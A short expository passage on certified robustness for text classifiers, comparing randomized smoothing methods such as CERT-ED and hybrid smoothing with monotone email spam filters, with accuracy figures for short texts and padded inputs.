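Small certificates would be more useful where a length limit leaves little room for padding, as in a text message. But smoothing works less well on short texts. On news items averaging 38 words, CERT-ED certified a median of three edits with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the ordinary classifier.

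Smoothing lowers accuracy much less if the program can limit it to the words an attacker might have added. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) tests this with a classifier that takes both text and images. When the program randomly corrupted half of the words anywhere in the text, accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8%. When it corrupted only words at the end that an attacker might have added, accuracy was 88.8%. These figures measure accuracy after smoothing, not certified accuracy.

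An email filter can't simply ignore padding, because nothing marks where the sales pitch ends, and a spammer can put the padding first. Monotone filters don't have to separate the two, because their guarantee covers any number of added words in any position, but the ones tested on email blocked far more legitimate mail.
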